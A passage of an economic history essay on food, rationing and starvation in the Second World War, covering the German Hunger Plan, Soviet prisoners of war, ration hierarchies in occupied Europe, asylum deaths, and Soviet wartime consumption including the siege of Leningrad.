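Bombing also makes the consumption figures harder to interpret. A family that buys a coat and a stove to replace those that burned adds to consumption but is no better off than before the raid. Allied bombers dropped over 25 times as many tons on Germany and occupied Europe as Germany dropped on Britain, and directly affected more than 25 million German civilians, about a third of the population. Harrison and Voth report that by the end of the war, two fifths of the urban housing in what became West Germany and West Berlin was gone. House building had stopped, and the towns there were short of 4.3 million dwellings, even though by 1946 they had 2.3 million fewer inhabitants than in 1939. For people in the bombed cities, this was a heavier loss than any cut in rations, and it lasted for years.

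### The limit to civilian sacrifice

German managers limited the effect of bombing on war production by moving labour and materials out of civilian work, so civilians bore more of the loss. The British survey compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had hardly been bombed. Total output in the heavily bombed towns was 13.7 percent lower than it would have been without the bombing, but war production was only 6 percent lower.

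Harrison and Voth call the civilian economy a shock absorber and argue that by 1944 little was left to take from it. They think fear also kept the regime from taking more from civilians. Bombing made Nazi leaders more afraid of another 1918, and Speer thought a few more raids like the one on Hamburg would finish Germany. The government set up special staffs to repair buildings and ordered more furniture and textiles for bombed-out families, although this took resources from the war effort.

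It is less clear whether these fears were justified. The American survey found that depressed workers did not necessarily produce less. Maja Adena, Voth and colleagues later used treason trials to date the beginnings of resistance groups in 911 German cities. In cities bombed at least once, the chance that a group would start operating was 17.6 percent in a month with a raid and 7.6 percent in a month without one. Raids became more frequent as Germany was losing the war, so defeat may explain part of the difference. Even in the bombed cities, few people resisted.

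It is also hard to tell whether the regime stopped cutting consumption because it feared for morale or because there was little left to cut. Germans were still consuming about three quarters as much in 1944 as in 1939, which suggests that a regime with no concern for morale could have taken more. But much of what remained was basic food and rent, and hungrier workers would have produced less. The limit on civilian sacrifice also does not explain the final collapse of war production very well. Harrison and Voth's own evidence suggests that disruption of the railways explains it better. In 1944 freight traffic collapsed in the 23 railway districts that the Allies bombed heavily but held up in the eight that they did not, and arms output fell a month or two after freight traffic did.

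Fear for morale best explains which goods the regime protected. The regime was willing to leave most adults without new clothes, but it reversed a cut in the bread ration within six months. It could restore the ration without too much harm to the war effort only because other Europeans were growing part of the food.

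## The Hunger Plan and rationing by usefulness in German-ruled Europe

In the spring of 1941 German officials prepared to take far more food from the Soviet Union, and they expected tens of millions of people there to starve. Historians call this the Hunger Plan. Its main author was Herbert Backe of the food ministry. The occupiers carried out only part of the plan, but they still killed millions. Elsewhere in Europe they fed people according to their race and, increasingly, according to the work Germany could get out of them.

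### Backe's reasoning

General Georg Thomas, who headed the war economy office of the armed forces high command, doubted that invading the Soviet Union would be economically worthwhile. According to Gibbons (1977), Hermann Göring, who controlled economic planning, dismissed Thomas's concerns. Göring had raised similar doubts with Hitler but failed to persuade him, and he now proposed to overcome the difficulties with an occupation policy quite unlike the one in Poland.

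On 2 May 1941 Thomas met Backe and other senior officials. The minutes, translated in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union* (1941), start from the premise that Germany could continue the war only if Russia fed all the German armed forces in the war's third year. In the translation, "many millions of people" would starve if Germany took what it needed. This understates the German original, quoted in *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* (Arnold and Lübbers, 2007), which has *zig Millionen*, tens of millions.

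Backe's agricultural staff set out the reasoning in guidelines dated 23 May. They believed that Soviet harvests were no larger than Russia's before 1914, although farmers were cultivating more land. Russia had exported a great deal of grain before 1914, but no longer did because its own people, above all in the growing cities, were eating it. The staff concluded that the surplus depended on how much people ate rather than on the size of the crop. If each person consumed 220 kilograms of grain a year instead of 250, and horses received a quarter less, Russia could again export almost as much as before. Among about 170 million people, the cut in human consumption alone would free some 5 million tons a year.

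A cut of 30 kilograms, or 12 percent, would have left people hungry but most of them alive if it had been spread evenly. However, the occupiers could not collect a little grain from every household, because peasants would hide, eat or sell it. Backe's staff thought they could get the same result by cutting off whole regions. Most of the surplus came from the black-earth lands of Ukraine, southern Russia and the Caucasus, while the forest zone to the north, with Moscow and Leningrad, depended on deliveries from the south. The guidelines contrast these regions with Poland, France and Belgium, where farms and towns lay so close together that the black market would always defeat a blockade.

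The forest zone would therefore receive nothing. Its industry would close, including the factories of Moscow, Leningrad and the Urals, and its people would go back to growing their own food. The planners exempted the Caucasian oil district and hoped to keep heavy industry running in the Donets basin, which lay inside the surplus zone. They also ruled out rationing in the deficit regions, because a ration would give the population a claim on the German administration.

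The French history site PHDN (1945) reproduces the passages that prosecutors read out at Nuremberg. The planners wrote that many tens of millions of people would "become redundant" and "either die or have to emigrate to Siberia". The planners knew that the railways could not carry them there. They also ruled out saving these people with grain from the south, since that would reduce Europe's supplies and Germany's ability to withstand the blockade. A third of the German armed forces would live on deliveries from France, and the other two thirds on food from the East.

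The guidelines also dealt with a smaller German shortage. The government was about to cut the German meat ration, and Hitler wanted the cut reversed by the autumn. Backe's staff thought only drastic seizures of Soviet livestock would make this possible.

On 1 June, Backe instructed officials bound for the East that "output alone is decisive" and that Russians had endured hunger for centuries and deserved no false pity (reproduced in Nuremberg.media, *12 Commandments of How to Deal With Russians*, 2021). Later that month, according to Lübbers's *Wehrmacht und Wirtschaftsplanung für das Unternehmen „Barbarossa“* (2010), Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke to his senior officers about reducing the Slavic population by 30 million.

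### Soviet prisoners of war

The largest group the Germans starved was captured soldiers, who could neither leave to look for food nor trade for it. The German army took more than 3 million Soviet prisoners in 1941, and about 2 million of them were dead by the start of February 1942. Historians estimate that between 300,000 and 500,000 died each month from October to January. Hunger was the main cause, though cold, typhus and shootings also contributed.

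Camp records from the General Government, the part of occupied Poland that Germany did not annex, show about 54,000 deaths among Soviet prisoners by 20 October 1941. Another 45,690 died in the next ten days. By mid-April 1942 the total had passed 290,000, out of roughly 360,000 men.

The most widely used estimate for the whole war is 3.3 million deaths among 5.7 million prisoners, though some historians put deaths as low as 2.8 million. By the higher estimate, about 1.3 million died after January 1942, an average of some 33,000 a month, or about a tenth of the rate in the first winter.

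Some historians blame that winter's deaths on a supply breakdown. The army was short of trains, and in the great encirclements it captured hundreds of thousands of exhausted men within days. Arnold and Lübbers consider it disproved that the army deliberately failed to prepare food for its prisoners so that they would die. But German planners had expected up to 2 million prisoners in the first eight weeks. In 1940 the army had captured a similar number in France and the Low Countries, and very few died.

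Whatever the army intended in June, in the autumn it deliberately cut food for prisoners who did not work. On 21 October its quartermaster general, Eduard Wagner, reduced their official ration from about 2,040 kilocalories a day to about 1,490, and many camps issued much less. In November he told a meeting of staff officers that these prisoners would have to starve. Transport difficulties help explain the food shortage, but Wagner chose which prisoners would go without.

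### Why whole regions could not be sealed

The army surrounded Leningrad and starved many of its people to death, but it never carried out the wider plan for the forest zone. Moscow and the Urals remained in Soviet hands. In the territory Germany did conquer, a few security divisions had to watch an area larger than Germany. The minutes of 2 May had already recorded this problem and a suggestion that the Reich Labour Service or reserve units could guard the land between the main roads, but nobody found enough men.

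City dwellers walked into the countryside and exchanged clothes, tools and furniture for flour. Peasants had reason to trade with them, since the occupiers offered little for grain. Backe's staff had assumed that distance would prevent a black market. It may have done so between Moscow and Ukraine, but Kyiv and Kharkiv were surrounded by farms.

German officials also needed some of the people they had meant to abandon. The army wanted railwaymen, mechanics and laundresses, and its commanders feared epidemics and revolt near their supply lines. These concerns saved some townspeople, but an armaments official reported in December 1941 that Kyiv was receiving no supplies. One common estimate puts deaths from starvation in Kharkiv, near the front, at 80,000, though others are far lower.

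The historian Timothy Snyder estimates that the Germans starved 4.2 million Soviet citizens to death. Most were prisoners of war or people trapped in Leningrad, both groups that the army could enclose. The occupiers starved far fewer people than they had planned, largely because they couldn't control the movement of people and food.

### Rations by race and usefulness

At a conference in September 1941, Göring ranked combat troops first for food, followed by other troops abroad, troops in Germany, German civilians and finally the people of the occupied countries. The ranking appears in a memorandum of the conference, read into the trial record that PHDN reproduces.

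That last group had its own hierarchy. The planners had ruled out rationing for the starving regions, but by the autumn their officials were rationing food in Soviet cities. The table shows the weekly maximum that *Directives for the administration of the occupied territories* (Rosenberg and Musset, 1941) prescribed from 4 November 1941. The last column uses the same calorie values as the table of German rations and counts potatoes at 70 kilocalories per 100 grams.

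| Group | Bread (grams) | Potatoes (grams) | Meat (grams) | Fat (grams) | Kilocalories a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No significant work | 1,500 | 2,000 | 0 | 70 | 790 |
| Useful work, north and centre | 1,500 | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,060 |
| Useful work, south | 2,000 | 2,500 | 100 | 100 | 1,080 |
| Heavy work, north and centre | 2,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 150 | 1,420 |
| Jews, and children under 14 | 750 | 1,000 | 0 | 35 | 395 |

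Even the heavy worker's ration was less than an adult needs to sit still all day, and officials were to issue these amounts only after meeting the demands of the army and the Reich. No more than a fifth of a city's population could receive the useful worker's ration. For the time being, nobody was to receive meat or fat, and officials were to keep rations as low as possible so that people would use up any food they had hidden. Officials would use posters to blame the Soviet government for the shortage.

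In Poland the hierarchy followed race more openly. By mid-1941 the official daily ration was 2,613 kilocalories for Germans, about 700 for Poles (669 in some works) and 184 for Jews in the ghetto. Nobody could live for long on the Polish ration, and Poles survived by buying food illegally, often from relatives in the countryside. Hans Frank, who governed the General Government, feared early in 1943 that 3 million of them would starve, and only that year's excellent harvest eased the shortage.

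Jews in the Warsaw ghetto relied on smugglers, many of them children. At the end of 1941 the ghetto's Jewish council surveyed what people were eating and found an average of about 1,125 kilocalories a day, six times the official ration. Intake varied widely, mostly according to who had money or a job. Council employees had about 1,665 kilocalories a day, while refugees from other towns had about 800. Smuggling delayed many deaths but could not feed the ghetto's roughly 450,000 people. About 83,000 died of hunger and disease between late 1940 and the summer of 1942, when the Germans began deporting the rest to the Treblinka extermination camp.

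#### The ghetto doctors' study

In February 1942 a group of about 28 Jewish doctors, led by Israel Milejkowski, began a systematic study of starvation in the ghetto's hospitals. They had smuggled in some of the instruments, and they were hungry themselves. They chose patients who had no other serious illness, as far as they could tell, to separate the effects of hunger from those of tuberculosis or typhus. These patients had been living on roughly 800 kilocalories a day, with very little protein and almost no fat.

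Many adults weighed between 30 and 40 kilograms. The doctors found that a starving body saves energy. The heart slows, blood pressure falls, and a patient lying still may use a third less energy than a healthy person. Patients felt cold, slept a great deal and lost interest in everything except food. Many developed oedema, swelling caused by retained water. Autopsies showed that the heart, liver and kidneys had shrunk, while the brain had kept most of its weight.

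The deportations of July 1942 ended the study. Most of the doctors soon died, but they had smuggled a manuscript out of the ghetto, and Emil Apfelbaum, one of the few survivors, prepared it for publication in 1946. The patients were ill enough to be hospitalized, so they do not represent the average resident. But the study remains one of the most detailed accounts of the effects of prolonged hunger on people with no other disease, because no ethical experiment could starve people so severely.

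### Feeding by output

By the autumn of 1941 the campaign in the East had lasted longer than the regime expected, and German industry was desperately short of workers. On 31 October Hitler agreed to use Soviet prisoners on a large scale in Germany, but the prisoners were dying. In a note printed in *Nazi occupation policies for the USSR*, a collection of translated documents, a German official urged haste because "lack of food and billets" was reducing the available manpower every day. The same set of notes includes a suggestion to feed the prisoners horses and cats.

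In December an economist attached to the armaments inspectorate in Ukraine sent Thomas a report asking who would produce anything if the Germans shot the Jews, let the prisoners die and starved the cities. In February 1942 Werner Mansfeld, a labour official, complained that only 1.1 million of 3.9 million Soviet prisoners were left and that half a million had died since November. Historians' estimates of the deaths since November are much higher, but even on Mansfeld's numbers the regime had destroyed a larger workforce than the one it was now trying to recruit.

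Rations for prisoners and forced labourers rose during 1942, though seldom by enough. Firms complained that the men they received from the East were too weak to work. Some managers responded with what officials called *Leistungsernährung*, or performance feeding. Günther Falkenhahn, who ran coal mines at Pless in Upper Silesia, cut the rations of workers who fell short of the norm and gave the food to those who exceeded it, so he needed no additional supplies. Other employers copied the scheme.

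An example shows why managers found this attractive. Suppose an employer has 22,000 kilocalories a day for ten prisoners. Each man needs 1,600 to stay alive and another 1,400 to do a full day's heavy work. If the employer shares the food equally, each man has 600 for work, and together they do the work of about four healthy men. If he feeds seven of them fully and leaves the other three with almost nothing, he gets the work of seven.

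The three men die within weeks. The employer loses no output as long as the regime can send three more. If replacements are scarce or the work takes months to learn, each death reduces his future output. The numbers are invented, and real bodies at first cover part of the gap by burning fat and muscle. But the example shows how the same concern for output could lead one manager to feed his workers and another to starve some of them.

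The nutrition scientist Heinrich Kraut, who studied industrial workers in wartime Germany, found that men given more food did more work. A bonus of cigarettes could make them work harder still, but they then lost weight until they were given more to eat. Punishment could not make up for a lack of food either. A worker who fell behind because he was hungry could not catch up on a smaller ration, so a scheme like Falkenhahn's further weakened men who were already weak.

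Even the SS changed its practice somewhat once it wanted concentration camp prisoners for arms production. At the end of 1942 about a tenth of prisoners were dying each month. The SS ordered camp doctors to reduce deaths and allowed food parcels, and by August 1943 it reported a monthly death rate of about 2 percent. Its figures omit the Jews it killed on arrival at Auschwitz without registering them. The death rate also rose sharply again in the last months of the war, when supplies collapsed and guards drove prisoners from camp to camp. Usefulness protected prisoners only while the regime needed their work, had food to spare and did not want them dead for other reasons.

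### Starvation in asylums

The regime applied the same principle to some Germans. Between January 1940 and August 1941 it gassed about 70,000 patients from psychiatric institutions. After Hitler halted that programme, doctors kept killing patients inside the institutions by overdosing them with sedatives and starving them.

In November 1942, Valentin Faltlhauser of the Kaufbeuren asylum recommended to a meeting of Bavarian asylum directors a diet of vegetables boiled in water, with almost no fat and little bread. Patients who ate nothing else died within about three months. On 30 November the Bavarian interior ministry told asylums to give better food, at the expense of other patients, to those who did useful work and to a few other groups, such as children judged capable of education. At Eglfing-Haar, near Munich, the director set up two "hunger houses" in which 444 patients died. The German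 psychiatrist Heinz Faulstich estimated that after the gassings stopped, roughly 90,000 patients died in German institutions from hunger, drugs and neglect.

In France, about 45,000 psychiatric patients died of hunger and related disease during the occupation. Max Lafont's book on these deaths, *L'Extermination douce* (1987), led some readers to conclude that the Vichy government had quietly copied the German killings. The historian Isabelle von Bueltzingsloewen re-examined the records for *L'Hécatombe des fous* (2007) and found no order to kill. French city dwellers supplemented official rations of around 1,200 kilocalories a day with food from gardens, relatives and the black market, but patients locked in asylums could not. Some had lost contact with their families, and staff stole part of what the kitchens received.

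French psychiatrists protested, and in December 1942 the government granted patients extra food. Deaths then fell, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of extermination. But ministers had known for many months that patients were dying, and they acted late, when people with more influence were also asking for supplements. Officials could cause these deaths without wanting anyone dead, by setting a ration that people had to supplement illegally to survive, applying it to patients who could not do so, and leaving it in place.

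German asylum patients had also starved on official rations during the First World War, when there was no killing programme. Faulstich attributes about 70,000 of their deaths to hunger.

### Was there one plan?

In a 2006 article, the historian Alex J. Kay compared the meeting of 2 May 1941 with the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. In his view, senior civil servants agreed to the deaths of millions at both meetings, joined by the armed forces at the one in May. Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction*, likewise treats the Hunger Plan as a programme of mass murder that the ministries openly discussed and the army shared.

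Arnold and Lübbers reply that Kay draws too much from a few lines of minutes. No list of those present survives. They accept that Thomas, Backe, an economics ministry official and General Wilhelm Schubert, who headed the economic staff for the East, attended, and think that Göring's deputy Paul Körner probably did too. They show that Alfred Rosenberg, the future minister for the occupied territories, was meeting General Alfred Jodl that day and did not see Thomas and Körner until the next. They think the minutes record Backe's demands, not a decision by the others. Thomas's memorandum of 5 May partly supports them, since he wanted to raise farm and factory output in the conquered lands and not simply strip them.

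They are probably right about who attended, but this does not clear the army's economic staff. Thomas could have recorded an objection to tens of millions of deaths but, as far as the surviving documents show, did not. The guidelines of 23 May also claim the approval of the highest authorities.

The historian Johannes Hürter prefers the term hunger "calculus", because the planners treated starvation as a foreseeable result of taking food. In his later dissertation, Lübbers keeps the word "plan" because officials had written down the intention before the invasion, but he treats it as planning for after a German victory. He finds that Christian Gerlach contradicts himself on this point. One of Gerlach's essays also describes the plan as meant for after the war, while his large study of Belarus, *Kalkulierte Morde* (1999), argues that it applied during the fighting.

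Nobody in this dispute denies that Backe worked out a policy of mass starvation on Hitler's instructions. But Kay himself found that the planners had no clear idea how to carry it out, and Hitler never signed the economic directive that Thomas was waiting for. The word "plan" fairly describes the intention, but it is misleading about the occupied cities, where officials improvised rations and roadblocks from week to week.

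#### Food and the murder of the Jews

Gerlach argues that food shortages help explain when and where the Germans sped up the killing of the Jews, but this is harder to settle. In August 1942 Göring ordered the rulers of occupied Europe to deliver far more food, and told them it was no concern of his if their people starved. That month officials in the General Government decided to feed only 300,000 of the 1.5 million Jews in their records, those whose work they needed. Frank noted that they were condemning 1.2 million Jews to death by hunger. He added that if the Jews did not starve, he hoped this would speed up other measures against them.

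The ration of 184 kilocalories a day understates how much food the Germans could save by killing Jews in the General Government, because Jews also bought food on the black market. For 1.2 million people, the ration amounted to only about 24,000 tons of flour a year. If they were actually eating 1,125 kilocalories a day, like people in the Warsaw ghetto, they consumed the equivalent of about 145,000 tons. The General Government sent several hundred thousand tons of grain to Germany in 1942–43, so the additional food mattered to officials who had to meet a quota.

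The timing of the killings does not fit Gerlach's explanation well enough for food to be the main cause. By August 1941 German units in the Soviet Union were already murdering whole Jewish communities, including skilled workers whom the army had asked to keep. The Germans had been killing Jews from Warsaw at Treblinka for two weeks before Göring's conference met, and Himmler had ordered the murder of most Jews in the General Government in July. In 1944 the regime deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary, a country that exported food. Gerlach can answer that officials had been discussing the food crisis since the spring of 1942, and the crisis probably did help them win arguments against employers who wanted to keep their Jewish workers. But the regime also killed Jews where food was plentiful and labour scarce, which shows that it chose its victims out of antisemitism, although shortages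 affected how soon it killed them.

### What Germany took from west and east

The planners of May 1941 ranked countries as well as individuals by usefulness. Their guidelines describe Belgian and French factories as far more important to the German war effort than Russian ones, and therefore reserve eastern grain for western Europe. French workers were short of food throughout the war, but no German plan called for starving their cities.

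Germany obtained much more from the west than from the east. It at first charged France 20 million marks a day for the occupation, far more than the troops there cost, and set an exchange rate that made French goods cheap for German buyers. The economists Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White estimate that these payments took more than a third of French output in 1941 and 1942 and about half in 1943. The historian Alexander Dallin estimated that the Reich received about a seventh as much from the occupied Soviet Union as from France.

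Dallin's comparison leaves out much of the food the German army ate inside the occupied territories. German forces and officials collected roughly 9 million tons of grain in the occupied Soviet territories over three years, and most of it never reached Germany. That was about 3 million tons a year, still less than the 5 to 10 million tons that planners in 1941 had expected to free just by cutting off the deficit zone. The retreating Soviet authorities had taken or wrecked many tractors, the German army requisitioned horses, and peasants had little reason to grow grain for an occupier who paid them almost nothing.

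Denmark was at the other extreme. German officials left its government in place until 1943 and paid its farmers good prices. The country had fewer than 4 million people but supplied roughly a tenth of the meat and butter that Germans ate, and Danes remained among the best-fed people in Europe.

The contrast with Ukraine does not show that mild treatment always yielded more, because France and Denmark were richer to begin with and the fighting there had lasted weeks or hours instead of years. Hunger also killed people outside the occupied east. In Greece, which normally imported much of its grain, Axis requisitions, the British blockade and the collapse of the currency caused a famine that killed perhaps 300,000 people. In the winter of 1944–45, a German ban on food transport, imposed after Dutch railway workers went on strike, contributed to as many as 22,000 deaths in the Netherlands. Germany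 fed western Europeans better while their farms and factories were supplying its war, but people whose work it did not need and whose food it could cut off had the least protection.

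## The Soviet Union, 1941–1945

The Soviet government had to feed the people in unoccupied territory without much of its best farmland. By November 1942 German forces held land where 42 percent of the population had lived before the war, according to *The USSR Home Front and World War II* (Haynes). The country had also been poor before the war. In 1940 farming employed 57 percent of its workers, and each produced only a third as much as a worker elsewhere in the economy, so millions had to stay on the land to feed everyone else.

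### What was left for civilians

Between 1940 and 1942, output fell by 34 percent and the military burden rose from 17 to 61 percent. The table, calculated from Harrison's estimates at 1937 prices, breaks the change down by sector.

| Output (1940 = 100) | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms industry | 369 | 455 | 498 |
| Armed forces | 220 | 230 | 237 |
| Civilian industry | 40 | 43 | 51 |
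| Agriculture | 39 | 44 | 65 |
| Construction | 30 | 32 | 42 |
| Transport and communications | 53 | 61 | 71 |
| Trade and catering | 34 | 32 | 37 |
| Civilian services | 61 | 66 | 81 |
| **Gross national product** | **66** | **73** | **87** |

Arms workers were more than twice as productive in 1942 as in 1940 because factories made long runs of a few standard models. But the number of farm workers halved, and each produced a fifth less because the army had taken the young men and horses.

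After military spending, the Soviet Union had 210 billion roubles' worth of goods and services left in 1940, but only 73 billion in 1942, even with foreign aid. Harrison (2008), in *Industry and the Economy*, puts gross investment in 1942 at zero. Factories were still installing some machines, but the country was using up its stocks of goods about as fast. Total consumption, public and private, was half its 1940 level.

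Consumption per head fell by less than total consumption, because Germany had also taken a large part of the population. Harrison puts it at about 40 percent below the prewar level through 1943, and a rough check supports him. In 1943 household consumption per worker was about three fifths of its 1940 level, and the workforce, including soldiers, had shrunk by a third. Total household consumption was therefore about 40 percent of its 1940 level. *Soviet Russia*, a chapter in a 1945 review of world grain supplies, estimates that the government was feeding about 140 million people in July 1943, including the army. If so, the number of civilians had also fallen by about a third, and consumption per civilian had fallen by roughly 40 percent. Rearmament had already pushed consumption below its prewar peak by 1940, so the fall from that peak was even larger.

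### Why the mobilization of 1942 was excessive

Harrison calls the mobilization of 1942 excessive because it took labour and materials from industries that the war effort needed. Arms factories could not run without steel, coal, electricity and food for their workers, yet the output of steel and fuel fell as much as that of consumer goods.

*Barbarossa* (Harrison, 1992) reports that monthly Soviet aircraft production fell from more than 2,200 in the third quarter of 1941 to barely 1,000 in the fourth. In December the industry delivered 39 percent of the planned aircraft and 24 percent of the planned engines. Early in January, shell production was at 20 to 30 percent of the plan. Moving factories east by rail caused part of this drop, which was temporary, and arms output soon rose again. But the civilian economy kept shrinking, and some relocated plants still stood idle at the end of 1942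 because nobody was available to run them.

Harrison thinks the country could not have kept up this effort for more than a few more months. The mobilization was excessive in that the country was consuming the people and equipment it would need to fight in 1943. But with the German army near Moscow and later at Stalingrad, a smaller effort might have lost the war before the damage to the economy mattered. Harrison credits the uncontrolled rush of 1941 with saving the arms industry.

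Workers also limited what the state could take from them. The government drafted millions for factories and building sites, but many fled the hunger and the barracks. The historians Wendy Goldman and Donald Filtzer, whose books Haynes reviews, cite an estimate that the economy received just over half of the workers mobilized for it in 1943. Even the arms industries got 30 percent fewer workers than they were allocated. Courts convicted workers of absence or illegal quitting 9.8 million times between 1940 and 1945, but workers kept leaving.

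In 1943 recovery at home and aid from abroad relieved the pressure. Output rose by 19 billion roubles and net imports by 11 billion, while military spending rose by 12 billion. The additional aid nearly covered the additional military spending, leaving most of the growth in home output for other uses. Aid equalled about 10 percent of output that year. Without it, the same military spending would have left 72 billion roubles for everything else, slightly less than in 1942, instead of 91 billion. After allowing for imports, the share of workers supplying or fighting the war fell from 52 percent to 42 percent.

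Households did not feel the relief that year. Their consumption per worker did not recover until 1944, when it reached about four fifths of the 1940 level. The government presumably used much of the gain to repair equipment and rebuild stocks. It also had to supply the territory that the army was winning back, where the retreating Germans had burned or carried off much of the harvest.

### The bread ration

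Rationing began in Moscow and Leningrad in July 1941. By November it covered bread and sugar in every town, and also meat, fish, fats and cereals in 43 industrial towns. A person's ration depended on age and work. The dates come from a chapter by Goldman, excerpted on Barnes & Noble's page for *Hunger and War*.

The table gives the rations in force in early 1944, which *Soviet Russia* took from press reports. The last column is calculated at 240 kilocalories per 100 grams of bread and 350 per 100 grams of cereals. The bread figure is probably too high, because wartime bread was wet and heavy.

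| Category | Bread (grams a day) | Cereals (grams a day) | Kilocalories a day from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual workers | 650–750 | 65 | 1,790–2,030 |
| Employees (office staff) | 450–550 | 50 | 1,250–1,490 |
| Adult dependants | 300 | 30 | 830 |
| Children | 300 | 40 | 860 |

Meat, fat and sugar would have added perhaps 200 kilocalories to a worker's ration and less than 100 to a dependant's, when shops had them. Underground coal miners received more than other workers. The rations of dependants and children had been a third higher in the spring of 1943, before a poor harvest and the return of lost territory forced a cut.

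Bread was the one food the state tried to deliver without fail, and officials investigated any stoppage at a bakery. Supplies of other foods were less certain. Ivan Bednov, who worked in an ammunition factory in Cheliabinsk in the Urals, complained in March 1943 that the canteen took workers' cereal coupons but gave them cabbage or stewed turnips. He wrote that five to seven sick people were dying each day in the factory's earth dugouts.

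Differences between ration categories reflected both people's need for food and their usefulness to the state. Goldman and Filtzer argue that the differences mainly reflected how much energy people needed. In a review of their book *Hunger and War*, Hessler (2016) notes that other historians think the state was favouring the workers it valued most. Energy needs explain the gap between miners and clerks well, but not the gap between clerks and adult dependants. An elderly woman who queued, cooked and looked after children needed nearly as much food as a clerk, yet her bread ration was at least a third smaller. In another review of the book, Alexopoulos (2018) adds that top managers, skilled workers and people in the arms industry also received more.

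### Farms, gardens and markets

The Soviet Union had less room than Britain or Germany to free grain for people by feeding less of it to animals, because its citizens already ate most of the crop before the war. Grain supplied about three quarters of their calories. Mills were also already turning about 90 percent of bread grain into flour. *Soviet Russia* estimates that further savings could raise the share of grain available to people by no more than 15 percent. The 1943 harvest supplied about 80 percent of the prewar amount per head, counting the people liberated that winter.

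#### Farm families

Collective farmers had no ration cards. They lived on what the state left them from the harvest and on the produce of their own small plots. Potatoes were their main food, with milk if they had a cow, and some people ate grass. By 1945 four out of five collective farmers were women. On a farm north of Moscow, groups of eight or ten women harnessed themselves to the plough because there were no horses.

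In the First World War, Russian peasants, like German ones, had held back food from the towns, and urban hunger helped bring down the tsar. Stalin's collectivization of farming around 1930 was partly meant to prevent a repeat. It gave the state first claim on the harvest, but it also caused a famine that killed millions. In every year of the war, the state took a larger share of the grain crop than it had in 1940. This kept the army and the towns supplied with bread and moved much of the shortage to the villages. The state kept its first claim on the harvest after the war, and in 1946–47 another famine killed 1 to 1.5 million people.

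#### Gardens and the private market

Town dwellers filled part of the gap in their rations by growing food. Factories ran their own farms, and families dug up any ground they could get. By 1943 the area under potatoes was nearly 30 percent larger than in 1938 on comparable territory, and the area under vegetables more than 80 percent larger. But an adult dependant who received 830 kilocalories a day and needed 1,900 would have had to eat about 1.5 kilograms of potatoes a day to make up the difference, or over 500 kilograms a year. Many newcomers had no seed potatoes or cellar, and nobody could harvest a crop in spring, when last year's had run out.

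The other source was the collective-farm market, but at its tenfold prices money bought very little. By Harrison's figures, the market accounted for 68 percent of spending in shops and markets in 1943 but only 24 percent of the goods sold, measured at 1940 prices. The volume sold there had fallen by more than a third since 1940. A widow living on her ration had little hope of paying, though a worker with something to trade could get milk or potatoes for a family.

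Most farmers did not get rich from high food prices. In 1942 farm households saved nearly two fifths of their cash income because there was almost nothing to buy, and the 1947 currency reform wiped out most of these savings. Peasants increasingly preferred to trade food for clothes and other goods, so families who had fled with one suitcase had little to offer.

The historian William Moskoff argued that the state left civilians to feed themselves. Goldman disagrees and emphasizes how much the state did to organize canteens, factory farms and gardens. Both are partly right, because the state supplied enough bread to keep most cardholders alive for a time but relied on them to find the rest of their food. That extra food was often the difference between lasting hunger and death.

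#### Food from abroad

American food helped Soviet civilians mainly by feeding the army, which left more home-grown food for everyone else. *Soviet Russia* estimates that grain shipments in 1943–44 were only 1 or 2 percent of the home supply. Fats were more important. By March 1944 the United States had sent about 690,000 tons of lard, pork fat, margarine and butter, enough to give 140 million people about 110 kilocalories each a day for a year. The army and a few privileged groups received most of the food aid, though some of the fat may have reached other civilians. But most of the fat arrived only after the summer of 1943, and Goldman and Filtzer date the army's main benefit to 1944.

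Iran, which Soviet and British troops had occupied in August 1941, was one of the main routes for this aid. When famine broke out there in 1942, Soviet officials were slow to help distribute food and kept taking some Iranian grain back to the Soviet Union. Haynes concludes that some Iranians died so that some Soviet citizens could live.

### Leningrad

Leningrad had no farms to rely on for food. German and Finnish forces cut the city's land routes in September 1941, when about 2.5 million civilians were still there, and Germany intended to starve them. Soviet leaders had been reluctant to evacuate people who were not needed for the defence because they feared this would signal a retreat.

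City officials cut the bread ration five times that autumn. From 20 November to 25 December manual workers received 250 grams a day and everyone else 125 grams. Those amounts of ordinary bread would provide 600 and 300 kilocalories, but bakers were adding cellulose and other fillers, so the rations provided less. People also had coupons for other food, but shops often had none to give them.

An adult who used 1,500 kilocalories a day but ate only 500 would have to burn nearly 4 kilograms of body fat a month to make up the difference. Many people who had been hungry for weeks had little more than that to lose. Muscle supplies far less energy per kilogram, so once the fat was gone they wasted away much faster. This helps explain why deaths kept rising after officials increased the ration at the end of December. About 11,000 people died in November and more than 50,000 in December. In January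 and February, around 100,000 people died each month, more than 4 percent of the city's population.

Men died sooner than women, and in greater numbers. They generally had less fat and larger bodies to maintain, and rations did not vary with body size. Doctors called starvation "nutritional dystrophy" and studied it as a disease. There was no great epidemic that winter, so starvation itself was the main cause of death, unlike in earlier Russian famines.

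Factory workers still received twice as much bread as other people after most factories had stopped for lack of power. Diarists came to see the ration categories as creating a class system, with canteen and shop staff at the top. Anyone whose ration card was lost or stolen early in the month could not get another until the next month, and was unlikely to survive without family or friends who would share their food.

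Trucks began bringing food across frozen Lake Ladoga in November, and by April they had evacuated about half a million people. Deaths fell during 1942, partly because supplies improved and partly because so many people had left or died. Estimates of the total vary. Harrison's 1998 chapter attributes a million deaths to hunger and related causes, while his later chapter gives a million for residents and soldiers on the Leningrad front combined. The Soviet government's wartime count was about 632,000, but it missed many unregistered deaths. The civilian toll was most likely between 632,000 and a million.

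### The factory towns

Before the war, the average Soviet town dweller had little more than 4 square metres of living space. In 1941 the evacuation sent over 1,500 factories east, many to towns without housing for the workers. Kamensk-Uralskii in the Urals grew from 50,000 people to 100,000 in a few weeks, with no spare housing and no sewers. If the town started at the national average, each resident was left with about 2 square metres, little more than the area of a single bed. Many workers slept beside their machines or in dugouts, which were pits roofed with timber and earth. Builders could do little about housing because they were putting up factory walls around equipment that was already running.

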